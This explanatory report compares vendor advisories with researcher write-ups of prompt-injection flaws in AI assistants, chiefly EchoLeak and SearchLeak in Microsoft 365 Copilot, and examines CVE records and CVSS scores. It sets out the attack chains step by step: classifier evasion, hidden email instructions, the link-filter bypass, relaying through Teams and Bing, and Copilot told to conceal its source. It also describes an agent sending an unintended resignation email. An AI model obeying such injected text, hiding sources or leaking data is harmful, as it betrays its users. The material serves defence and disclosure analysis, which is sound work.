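# Vendor advisories and researcher disclosures for AI assistant vulnerabilities, and how to tell whether a fix works

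## How AI assistants are attacked and how flaws are reported

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer questions or carry out tasks for a user. Examples include Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Code. Many assistants can open the user's mail and files, browse the web, edit code or operate other programs. Like other software, assistants have security flaws, which outside researchers look for and report to the vendor, the company that makes the product.

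The vendor may then publish an advisory describing the vulnerability and its remedy, and the finder (the person or firm that discovered and reported the flaw) may publish a separate account, called a researcher disclosure. Sometimes only one of these appears, or neither. Anyone who relies on these products therefore needs to know how the two accounts differ, how an outsider can check a vendor's claim to have fixed a flaw, and how much evidence should be enough to believe it.

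### What an assistant reads

A user's one-line request is usually only a small part of the text that the model processes. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, names web pages, emails, shared documents and data returned by programs the assistant calls as other sources. A coding assistant also reads bug reports and source code, including its comments. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes an agent told to read a bug report and fix the problem it describes. Whoever writes the report can add their own instructions to it.

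Each of these sources is an entry route through which an attacker's text can reach the assistant. A plain text file is enough. The attacker can also hide the words from human readers by making them white on a white background.

Before the model runs, the product joins the user's request with all this outside material. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes the result as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), all handled by the same layers regardless of origin. No hard boundary in the architecture separates instructions from data. Prompt injection exploits the lack of a boundary. It is text that an assistant takes as an instruction although it did not come from someone entitled to give one.

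Security engineers tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older and better understood attack on databases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the comparison is dangerous. In an SQL injection, the attacker types a database command into a web form, for example in the name field, and a poorly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database cannot run the input, whatever it contains.

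A language model has no such separate slots. It predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, the request and the hidden line are both just text that affects the prediction. Developers can put markers around the CV, label it as untrusted or warn the model about it. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), such measures are useful but create no hard security boundary. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. OpenAI conceded much the same in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), which said the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

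### An invented attack

Suppose Anna, who buys parts for a manufacturer, uses an assistant with access to her mailbox. A stranger sends her an email that looks like a supplier's enquiry. The stranger has also written instructions for the assistant in white type below the visible text. They tell it to find the latest price Anna's firm has agreed with another supplier, and to end its answer with a picture whose web address contains that price.

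Anna never opens the email. In the afternoon she asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail. The product fetches the messages, including the stranger's, and passes them to the model with her request. The model writes a decent summary and adds the address of the picture. To display the picture, Anna's browser has to request it from the attacker's server, and the request contains the price, which the attacker reads in the server's log. Anna sees a summary and perhaps a small blank square.

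Sending a victim's data to an attacker is called exfiltration. Here, the data leaves in the picture's address. Microsoft describes several other methods. A clickable link can also carry data in its address, but the user has to click on it. An assistant that can write to a public code repository can post the data there. If the attacker can observe whether the assistant called a certain tool, the assistant can leak a single bit of information by calling it or not calling it.

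Anna is made up, but the same pattern has been found in real products. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses a case that security researchers at Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported in January 2025. Commenting on that case, the programmer Simon Willison counted a dozen products in which similar thefts were already known. He calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way for data to get out.

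Some attacks cause harm through the assistant's actions and don't need a way to send data out. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal OpenAI test in which a planted email led a browser agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had wanted an out-of-office reply. The agent clicks and types in the browser as its user would, and OpenAI acknowledges that this usefulness also makes it "a higher-value target".

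### Fixes and mitigations

A fix removes a flaw, while a mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. This distinction is hard to apply to AI assistants.

In Anna's case, the vendor might train a filter to recognise hostile emails. That is a mitigation, since a differently worded email may get past the filter. Or the vendor might stop the product from loading pictures from unknown servers, which closes that exit route whatever the model writes. Microsoft says it did something similar after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported exfiltration through images, and that it later blocked other routes, including certain untrusted links.

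Whether blocking the picture counts as a fix depends on how the flaw is defined. The vendor has stopped data from leaving through a picture, but a stranger's email can still steer the assistant. An attacker can therefore look for a variant, a new attack that reaches the same result by altering part of the old one.

Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, likewise advises in its rules against counting behaviour without a security impact. This position is defensible because models are meant to let text influence their output, and much of that influence is harmless. But it allows a vendor to truthfully announce that a vulnerability is fixed while the injection still works. A researcher who tests the injection and a vendor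 who tests the route by which data would leave can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and both may be right.

### From private report to public notice

Most vendors and many finders follow some form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes after the vendor has had time to act. The name goes back to Microsoft's July 2010 post *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which proposed it as a replacement for "responsible disclosure". Microsoft wanted to move past a long quarrel with advocates of full disclosure, and argued that publishing details makes exploitation much more likely. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners.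 The guide warns, however, that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because malicious actors may find the same flaw on their own.

In Anna's case, the process would start with a report, in which the finder tells the vendor the input, the output and how to reproduce the flaw. Finding the right address can be hard. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI systems and found that many AI researchers did not know of the existing ones, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.

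A bug bounty is a payment to people who report flaws that could allow an attack. Vendors can run a bounty programme themselves or hire a firm to run it. Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through HackerOne and OpenAI through Bugcrowd, both of them bounty platforms, while Google has its own programme. CISA and its partners urge vendors to check that an outside bounty programme does not use non-disclosure agreements to prohibit coordinated disclosure.

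The vendor's staff then triage the report. They acknowledge it and judge whether the flaw is real and how urgent it is, normally by trying to reproduce the attack. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a long-established coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests acknowledging reports within two or three business days and notes that some contain too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. This problem is worse for AI assistants. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, but most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to open-ended fields with no standard format.

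The vendor's engineers then prepare a fix. CISA advises them to look for other flaws of the same class and to share the fix with the researcher, who can confirm that it resolves the reported problem. CERT/CC also gives the reporter the job of confirming the fix. This is usually the only time an outsider tests the fix before the public hears of it, and the testing is done in private and only if the vendor invites it.

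A flaw may also receive a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue with a number that everyone can cite. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, assign these numbers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), many CNAs are suppliers that assign numbers to flaws in their own products, and the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first opportunity to do so. As a result, the supplier often writes the official entry about a flaw in its own product. The record often includes a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated from a description of the vulnerability using a formula called CVSS.

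Finally, the vendor publishes its advisory and the finder publishes a write-up. A coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA can step in if the two sides cannot agree or if the flaw affects several vendors. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the goal is for the vendor, the agency and the person who reported the flaw to publish at the same time.

### Hosted services and chance

This process grew up around software that customers install. When the vendor releases a new version, a third party can compare it with the old one to see what changed. Most assistants are hosted services that run on the vendor's computers, so customers neither install the updates nor see them. Claude Code is a partial exception, because developers install the program but the model behind it runs on a server. In CERT/CC's terms, a cloud provider can be both the vendor and the deployer, the party that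 puts the remedy into operation.

Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) says that cloud providers used to keep quiet about flaws on their own servers unless customers had to act. Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers don't need to do anything, with a tag that marks the product as exclusively hosted. Google Cloud made a similar promise, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Both promises concern critical flaws, which leaves vendors a good deal of discretion over the rest.

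A silent fix is one that a vendor ships without mentioning the flaw. The standard objection is that fewer customers install such fixes, but this doesn't apply to a hosted service, because the vendor can update it for every customer. Anna's employer would still want to know whether its prices leaked before the change, and nobody outside the vendor can inspect the change.

An outsider can still send the hostile email again and see what happens. But a second difference from ordinary software is that a language model's output is partly random, so the same email may fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. Researchers therefore use an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, which they can't estimate well from a single failed attempt.

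An attack's wording also affects whether it works. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that one model withheld a secret under every obvious attempt to extract it, but leaked it reliably when the researchers presented the same leak as a routine technical requirement. The researchers caution that such rates depend on the wordings they chose. A vendor's test that finds no leaks depends just as much on the wordings the vendor tried.

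If the stranger's email no longer works on Anna's assistant, the vendor may have blocked the route the attack used to send data out. The vendor may instead have set a filter to recognise that one email, or replaced the model for unrelated reasons, or the attack may have failed by chance during the test. Anna can't tell these explanations apart just by using the assistant.

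## What a vendor advisory says

Microsoft published its advisory on EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, on 11 June 2025. Aim Labs, the Aim Security research team that found the flaw, disclosed it publicly the same day. Microsoft's advisory takes less than a minute to read. Aim Labs and the press described the flaw in detail, so a reader can check each line of the advisory against their accounts.

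### The fields of the record

The notice has two versions. One is the CVE record in the public catalogue, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) copies in full. The other is the advisory in Microsoft's Security Update Guide, the company's website for security notices. The advisory adds a short answer to customers and some statements about exploitation. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces that text.

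**Description.** In one 16-word sentence, Microsoft states that "Ai command injection" in M365 Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The sentence doesn't mention email, pictures or files. Microsoft's descriptions of other Copilot flaws are no more specific. The descriptions in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) are identical except for the product's name, so readers can't use them to tell the two flaws apart.

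The **weakness class** comes from CWE, a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. Microsoft first chose CWE-77, command injection, which still appears in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The record now lists CWE-74, a broader class for programs that fail to neutralise special elements in output before another component uses it, and includes no reason for the change. Neither class describes prompt injection well, since the hostile email consisted of ordinary sentences with no special elements to neutralise. CWE-74 fits the later part of the attack, in which Copilot's answer contained a link that its filter should have removed.

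Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The codes behind the score mean that an attacker could work over the network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by the victim. They also record a high loss of confidentiality, a slight loss of integrity and harm beyond the vulnerable component. The US National Vulnerability Database disagreed on the last two points and scored the flaw 7.5.

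**Temporal codes.** Three more codes follow, E:U, RL:O and RC:C. STAR Labs spells them out for the other Copilot flaw, which has the same string: exploit code unproven, official fix available, report confirmed. CVSS calls them temporal because they can change over time, and each one multiplies the base score. "Unproven" multiplies it by 0.91, "official fix" by 0.95 and "confirmed" by 1. The sum for a flaw scored 9.3 is

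9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.04,

which CVSS rounds up to 8.1. With no remedy at all, the middle factor would be 1 and the result 8.5. The claim that an official fix exists therefore lowers the score by 0.4.

The vendor picks the remedy code itself, and the formula requires no proof. The options are "official fix" (RL:O), "temporary fix", "workaround", "unavailable" and "not defined". Many defences against prompt injection are permanent mitigations, which none of these codes describes. A vendor may write RL:O whether it has trained a better filter or closed an exit route.

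The "unproven" rating now looks out of date. Vulners' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists exploit code on GitHub from 27 June 2025, and CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* counts six public examples. Microsoft updated its part of the record in February 2026 but left the rating unchanged. The published programs may never have worked, since Microsoft had already changed the service and the people who wrote them had no old copy of Copilot to test them on. But Aim Labs had a working demonstration in January 2025, so at best "unproven" meant that nobody had published code yet.

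**Version and hosting.** The Copilot record carries the tag for exclusively hosted services. It marks the product as affected from version "-" onwards and gives no version at which the problem ends, whereas a record for installed software would list version numbers. CVEFeed advises customers to update Copilot "to the latest version", but they have no way to do so. *Microsoft CVE Summary*, a collection of the company's other advisories from that month, shows what customers usually get. For a flaw in .NET, which developers install, Microsoft names the repaired version, 8.0.17, and links to the update, so customers can check it against the version they have installed.

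The same collection suggests that caution about helping attackers doesn't fully explain why Microsoft says so little about Copilot. For a Windows flaw in the same month, Microsoft explained what kind of malformed message an attacker would send, to what kind of server, and that the attack needed many of them. The only question Microsoft answers about EchoLeak is why there is no update to install.

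**Acknowledgements.** Microsoft credits Aim Labs and Arantes, a Microsoft employee. The CVE record lists no credits. Readers can't tell whether Arantes found the flaw independently or found further problems during the repair.

**Exploitation.** The advisory has three entries on exploitation: "Publicly Disclosed: No", "Exploited: No" and "Exploitation Less Likely". CISA added its own assessment to the CVE record. It rated exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total", and judged that attackers could automate the attack. According to the change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), CISA had rated the impact as "partial" on the day of publication and raised it to "total" within three days. Aim's account was public by then.

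### What the other accounts add

Ravia (2025) describes the attack for Aim Labs in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. It began with an email to an employee, which could come from any outside address. Microsoft's classifier, a program trained to spot injected instructions, was supposed to stop such text from reaching the model. Aim got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, without mentioning Copilot or AI.

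Copilot also had to retrieve the email when the employee asked a question. It searches the mailbox and other company sources for relevant material, so Aim wrote a long email with sections on common office topics, such as onboarding and leave. Copilot retrieved the email for many kinds of questions, followed the instructions in it and put the most sensitive information it could find into a web address.

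Microsoft had two more defences to stop data leaving Copilot. The first removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed links written in a less common format that the chat window also accepted. Aim used that format to insert a picture, which a browser loads without a click. The second was a content security policy, a list of the servers from which the browser may load pictures. The list didn't include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. When the browser requested the picture through Teams, Teams sent the data to the attacker's server.

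Aim had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared sites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation. The Teams route didn't require this. Aim calls it a zero-click attack, although the victim still has to ask Copilot something. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* notes that in Aim's demonstration video the victim asks about a subject that the hostile email mentions. The email also contained an instruction not to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't list it as a source.

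Most of the dates come from *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), which includes an interview with Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss. Aim contacted Microsoft after finding the flaw in January. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found additional security issues around the flaw in May. The work took five months, which Gruss considered very long for a problem of this kind. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

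The later paper *EchoLeak* dates the final server-side fix to May. This date is less certain than the others because the paper relies on public material, does not reproduce the attack, and cites Aim for the date, although Aim's write-up has no timeline. The CVE record also shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April, the month of the first attempted fix.

Aim has given conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves, and the advisory doesn't resolve the conflict. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. According to Aim's FAQ page, also titled *EchoLeak*, Copilot's default configuration was to blame, and organisations can tell Copilot to ignore external emails or use labels that restrict sensitive data. If the FAQ is right, an administrator could have blocked the attack's entry route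 before Microsoft did anything.

A customer with only the advisory and the CVE record would have been left with these gaps:

| What a customer might ask | Advisory and CVE record | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| How did the attacker's text get in? | Not stated | By email, from any sender (Ravia) |
| What could leak? | "Information" | Chat history, mail, files, Teams messages and anything else in Copilot's context (Ravia) |
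| Which defences failed? | Not stated | The injection classifier, the link filter and the list of permitted servers (Ravia) |
| How did the data get out? | "Over a network" | In a picture's address, relayed by Teams (Ravia) |
| When did Microsoft learn of the flaw? | Not stated; number reserved on 9 April 2025 | January 2025 (Goldman) |
| When did the attack stop working? | Not stated | May 2025, on weak authority (*EchoLeak*) |
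| Did the first repair hold? | Not stated | No; Microsoft found more problems in May (Goldman) |
| What did Microsoft change? | Not stated | Reportedly the handling of links and pictures, and new options to exclude outside messages (*EchoLeak*) |

The last row matters most to anyone who wants to test the fix, and even the outside evidence for it is second-hand. According to Ravia, Aim reported several attack chains to Microsoft, the main one made up of three vulnerabilities, and found more vulnerabilities during the research. Microsoft's record has one number and one sentence, so readers can't tell how many of these problems it covers.

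### When a vendor issues an advisory

A few years earlier, Microsoft probably would not have published a CVE for EchoLeak. The CVE catalogue was created to track flaws in software that customers control. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, a CNA had to check whether a flaw existed only in an online service before assigning it a number.

Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the CVE Program had changed its rules in 2019 to accommodate cloud services. *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020), the edition in force in 2022, allowed a CVE number for a cloud flaw if it "requires customer or peer action to resolve" (rule 7.4.4). In keeping with this rule, Microsoft told customers of Azure, its cloud platform, that a CVE "indicates that action is needed from customers", and said it sent direct notices only to those who needed to act.

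The CVE Program's board approved version 4.0 of the rules in May 2024, and they took effect on 8 August, according to Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*. Under the new rules, a CNA should disclose a flaw and assign it a CVE number if it "has the potential to cause significant harm" or if it requires action or risk assessment by someone other than the CNA or supplier. Microsoft noted in its June 2024 post that, because of the "or", a harmful flaw now qualifies even when customers don't need to do anything. EchoLeak is such a flaw. Microsoft added a column to its guide showing whether customers need to act, and a filter for those who don't want to read about flaws that require no action from them.

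The new rule uses "should", and the CNA itself applies it. Microsoft's promise covers only flaws that Microsoft itself rates critical. In the June 2026 Copilot advisory, Microsoft rates the flaw critical but gives it a base score of 6.5, which CVSS classes as medium. Microsoft's judgement led to more disclosure here than the score would have. It could just as easily lead to less, and outsiders wouldn't know because there would be no advisory.

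The CVE Program has revised the rules twice since. Version 4.1.0 took effect in May 2025, four weeks before the EchoLeak advisory, and the current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. The current version's contents page still lists separate sections on deciding what is a vulnerability, assigning a number and the CNA's judgement. Microsoft appears to have kept its 2024 policy. *February 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists later Microsoft posts on machine-readable files and website features, but none that replaces the promise on cloud flaws, and the June 2026 advisory still refers to the 2024 post.

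Vendors now routinely publish advisories that require no action from customers. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Quietly Patches 8 Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* reports that Microsoft published eight on one Thursday in May 2026, all for critical flaws in its cloud services. Five of the flaws had the maximum score of 10.

### Where vendors publish

Microsoft's Security Update Guide covers both hosted and installed products. It lists EchoLeak, a flaw in a hosted product, and a 2026 flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, which developers install. The entry for the 2026 flaw links to the updates. Only notices for installed products give readers an update to check.

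Makers of installed coding tools often publish on GitHub instead, next to the program's code or release notes. GitHub is a CNA and can assign the number, so a small company doesn't have to become one. The maker of Cursor, an AI code editor, published there in August 2025 for the flaw in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-54132* (2025). The record's title names the faulty part, a tool for drawing diagrams, and the action an attacker could trigger, fetching an arbitrary image. The title is more informative than Microsoft's full description of EchoLeak, which also leaked data through an image. Anthropic also published advisories for Claude Code on GitHub in 2025, as did OpenAI for its coding tool Codex.

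Google Cloud publishes security bulletins, but its promise to number critical flaws covers only its cloud products, which don't include the consumer Gemini app. GitHub advisories don't suit ChatGPT or Claude's web and phone apps well, because these are hosted services. A company can therefore publish useful information about the tool its customers install but almost none about the assistant they open in a browser.

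### "Fully mitigated"

Microsoft states in the EchoLeak advisory that it has "already" and "fully" mitigated the vulnerability. The June 2026 Copilot advisory repeats that sentence word for word. Stock wording can be true, but it contains no information about the particular flaw.

To use the word "fully" honestly, Microsoft has to know that every attack chain Aim reported now fails on every server that runs Copilot. It should also know that close variants fail, or the word means very little. Microsoft wrote in its 2022 post that its engineers look for variants and root causes and test their changes before release. Deployment records could show when the change reached the last server, and test records could show how often the attack worked before and after it, over enough attempts to allow for the randomness of the model's output.

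The history of EchoLeak is a good reason to ask for such records. If Microsoft had published the sentence in April, after its first attempted fix, the problems it found in May would have contradicted it. By June the company had presumably dealt with those problems. But a spokesperson told Goldman that Microsoft had updated its products "to mitigate this issue" and was still adding further "defense-in-depth measures". The two statements are compatible, since a vendor can block an attack and then add more defenses, but it is unclear which defenses "fully" refers to. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting remedy would need either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. It seems unlikely that Microsoft had redesigned Copilot by June. The most natural reading is that it had closed the reported routes, but an attacker's email could still influence what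 the assistant wrote.

### "No customer action required"

This is the easiest of the three statements to support in its narrow sense. Once Microsoft has deployed the change everywhere, customers have nothing left to do, and the deployment record is enough to show it. Microsoft writes in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve".

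A busy administrator may also take it to mean that there is nothing to investigate, but that would be true only if Microsoft knew that nobody had used the flaw against that particular customer. If somebody had, the customer might need to change passwords that had appeared in emails, warn business partners or notify a regulator, even though none of these steps would "resolve" the flaw. The CVE rules also distinguish between acting on a flaw and assessing the risk from it, since they refer to "action or risk assessment". Security Point Break argues that security teams still need to find out whether they were exposed, whether to review their logs and whether attackers had an opportunity before the repair.

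To search old mail for the EchoLeak attack, an administrator would have needed to know that it arrived by email, roughly what the email looked like and which months to search. Microsoft's notice contains none of this. Aim's write-up supplies the first two, and Goldman's article helps with the third, although nobody has published the date when Copilot became vulnerable. Customers' own records of what Copilot read might also have been incomplete, because another researcher later found that it could summarise a file without leaving an entry in the audit log.

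### "No evidence of exploitation"

Reports of EchoLeak contain several versions of this claim, of different strengths. The paper *EchoLeak* reports Microsoft's statement that there was no evidence of exploitation in the wild. The advisory lists "Exploited: No". Microsoft's spokesperson told Goldman that the company had addressed the issue "before our customers were impacted", and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. The first claim would be true even if Microsoft had barely looked for evidence, but the last is true only if no attack succeeded anywhere, which is very hard to establish after the fact.

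Microsoft doesn't fill in "No" automatically. In 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in Power Pages, its hosted website builder, before Microsoft fixed it, and CISA added the flaw to its public list of exploited vulnerabilities. So the entry for EchoLeak is some evidence that Microsoft knew of no attack. How strongly this suggests that there was no attack depends on whether Microsoft would have noticed one.

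To support the stronger claims, Microsoft would have to search the whole period in which the attack was possible, starting well before Aim's report in January if the weakness was older. It would need the text of the outside emails that Copilot retrieved, the answers that Copilot wrote and the addresses of any pictures in those answers. An attack would be hard to identify from the emails alone, because Aim wrote its own to look like ordinary office correspondence and a real attacker would have used different wording. *EchoLeak* recommends that organisations log prompts, sources and outgoing traffic for this kind of investigation, while respecting privacy. These logs are sensitive because they contain the mail and documents that the assistant has read, and a vendor may have good reason to delete them early.

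The search for past attacks may have been easier than usual because, in the version of the attack that needed no click, the stolen data passed through Microsoft's own Teams service on its way to the attacker. If that service kept a log of the addresses it fetched, Microsoft could look for long or odd addresses on unfamiliar servers and match them with Copilot sessions at the same moment. Ordinary link previews would produce a lot of similar traffic, but a careful search that found nothing would be real evidence for "Exploited: No". Such a search would not cover the version with a clickable link, where the victim's browser contacts the attacker directly. Neither the advisory nor the statement to Goldman mentions which logs Microsoft searched or how far back they went.

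## What a researcher's disclosure says

Varonis, which sells data security software, found the Copilot flaw CVE-2026-42824 and named it SearchLeak. It published its own account on 15 June 2026, eleven days after Microsoft's advisory. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes the attack step by step, demonstrates it, explains what an attacker could have stolen and advises customers what to do.

### The attack chain

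The attack only required the victim to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link opens the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, where employees search their company's mail, calendars and files, and it can include a search query. Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms, so an attacker could use it to tell Copilot to find an email and put the email's title into the address of an image.

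Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in Copilot's answer into plain text so that the browser would not act on it. But Copilot's answers appear on screen as it writes them, and the safeguard ran only once the answer was complete. By then the browser had already requested the picture. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes acts first.

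The page also had a content security policy, a list of permitted servers like the one that had failed in EchoLeak. The list left out the attacker's server but included Bing, whose image search fetches any picture address it receives. The attacker's picture address therefore pointed to Bing and contained a second address, on the attacker's server, with the email's title in it. Bing fetched the second address, and the attacker could read the title in that server's log. Making a trusted server fetch an address the attacker chooses is called server-side request forgery.

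Taler argues that the attack needed all three weaknesses. If Copilot had not acted on the query, the attacker could not have put a picture in the answer. If the safeguard had run earlier, the picture would have become harmless text. If Bing had not been on the list, the browser would have blocked the request. This helps in judging the repair because it identifies three places where Microsoft could have stopped the attack. Taler doesn't say which Microsoft chose.

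### The demonstration and the claims

In Taler's worked example, a single email title leaves the company. The title is a good choice because it contains a security code, and many services put login codes in subject lines.

Taler claims a much larger impact, including exposure of emails, meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans. He infers this because Copilot can read whatever the user can read, and the attacker decides what it looks for. The inference is reasonable, but the worked example doesn't show a document being sent to the attacker, and a web address can hold only a limited amount of text. Taler also calls the attack silent, but acknowledges that the victim can briefly see Copilot "thinking" and that the answer may look odd.

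Microsoft's record of the same flaw has little of this:

| | Microsoft's record | Taler's write-up |
|---|---|---|
| Product | M365 Copilot | Copilot Enterprise Search |
| Entry route | Not stated | A link with instructions in its search query |
| Victim's part | "Required", in a code | One click |
| Weakness | Command injection | Obeyed query, late safeguard, Bing as relay |
| Exit route | "Over a network" | A picture request, relayed by Bing |
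| What could leak | "Information" | An email title in the example; mail, calendar and files by inference |
| Severity | Critical, 6.5 | "Critical", no score |
| Date of the report to Microsoft | Not stated | Not stated |
| Remedy | "Fully mitigated" | "Patched" |
| Exploitation | "Exploited: No" | Not stated |
| Advice | None needed | Look for suspicious Copilot links; review the list of permitted servers |

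An administrator who knows what the links looked like can also use the advice to search old mail and web logs for them, though Taler doesn't mention this. The disclosure is weaker on the fix. Taler states that Microsoft has patched the flaw but doesn't say whether Varonis tried the attack again afterwards, so the statement may only repeat Microsoft's claim.

Working from the record alone can lead to the wrong advice. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) includes an attack scenario that software generated from the record's data. In it, the attacker sends a poisoned email or document, and the site advises companies to limit the outside content that Copilot reads. SearchLeak's instructions actually arrived in a link, so filtering incoming documents would not have stopped them, though the guess was sensible because EchoLeak worked that way. The site labels the scenario hypothetical,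 but it was still there on 19 June, four days after Varonis published the real one.

### Why the scores differ

Microsoft scored SearchLeak 6.5, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) reported the difference on the day Varonis published its disclosure. Each score is calculated from a vector, a string of eight codes that describe the flaw. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists both vectors in its change history.

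Microsoft's rating and the database's both describe an attack that works over a network (AV:N), is not complex (AC:L) and needs no account (PR:N). In both, the harm stays within the vulnerable component (S:U), and the flaw has a high impact on confidentiality (C:H) but none on integrity or availability (I:N, A:N). The ratings differ only on user interaction, which is required in Microsoft's (UI:R) but not in the database's (UI:N).

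CVSS version 3.1 gives each code a number. For a flaw with these codes, the base score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place. The impact part depends on confidentiality, integrity and availability, where "high" counts as 0.56 and "none" as 0:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 3.595

The exploitability part multiplies the values for network, complexity, account and user interaction:

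exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × UI = 4.573 × UI

UI is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not. The two scores are therefore

Microsoft: 3.595 + 4.573 × 0.62 = 6.430, rounded up to 6.5

Database: 3.595 + 4.573 × 0.85 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5

So the one code accounts for the whole gap, and it also moves the flaw from the "medium" band to the "high" band.

Microsoft's code is correct because the attack works only if the victim clicks. Varonis, which found the vulnerability, stresses this by calling it a one-click attack, so its disclosure supports the lower of the two scores.

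The database probably got this wrong because its analyst had so little information. The analyst entered the vector on 8 June, a week before Varonis published, when the public description was a single sentence from Microsoft that doesn't mention a click. Microsoft's code was already in the record and the analyst could have copied it, but the database's staff make their own assessments. NIST's *CVE-2026-26995 Detail*, a page from the US standards institute that runs the database, says the staff use publicly available information. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2026), which compares the database's codes with GitHub's, includes a flaw whose attack route an analyst changed from "local" to the more serious "network" because of a "lack of available Information". Something similar may have happened with SearchLeak, although the change history gives no reason.

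Press reports didn't clear this up. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026), the database had "assessed" the flaw as needing no user interaction, which makes it sound as if somebody had tested it. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* says there was no disagreement and reports a score of 6.5 from both Microsoft and the database. The reporter may have seen Microsoft's score on the database's page, which also displays scores from other sources.

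Another code in Microsoft's vector for SearchLeak is questionable, though nobody seems to have disputed it. Microsoft recorded harm beyond the vulnerable component for EchoLeak but not for SearchLeak, although in both attacks the stolen data left through a second Microsoft service. CVSS uses a slightly different formula when harm spreads this way, and changing that one code would give SearchLeak a score of 7.4.

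### From "critical" to 10 out of 10

Microsoft labeled a flaw "Critical" that it had given a CVSS score of 6.5, although the CVSS "critical" band starts at 9.0. The two ratings can differ because the label comes from Microsoft's own four-step scale, on which "Critical" is the top step.

Taler wrote that Microsoft had given the flaw "a max severity rating of critical", which is accurate if the reader knows which scale it refers to. *New attack turned Microsoft 365 Copilot into 1-click data theft tool* (Toulas, 2026), a news report from the same day, reworded this as "a maximum severity, critical rating". TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* then cited BleepingComputer, which had published Toulas's report, and gave the rating as "10/10 critical". TechRadar seems to have assumed that a maximum rating must be a 10. Its headline also told readers to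 "patch now", which customers of a hosted service cannot do.

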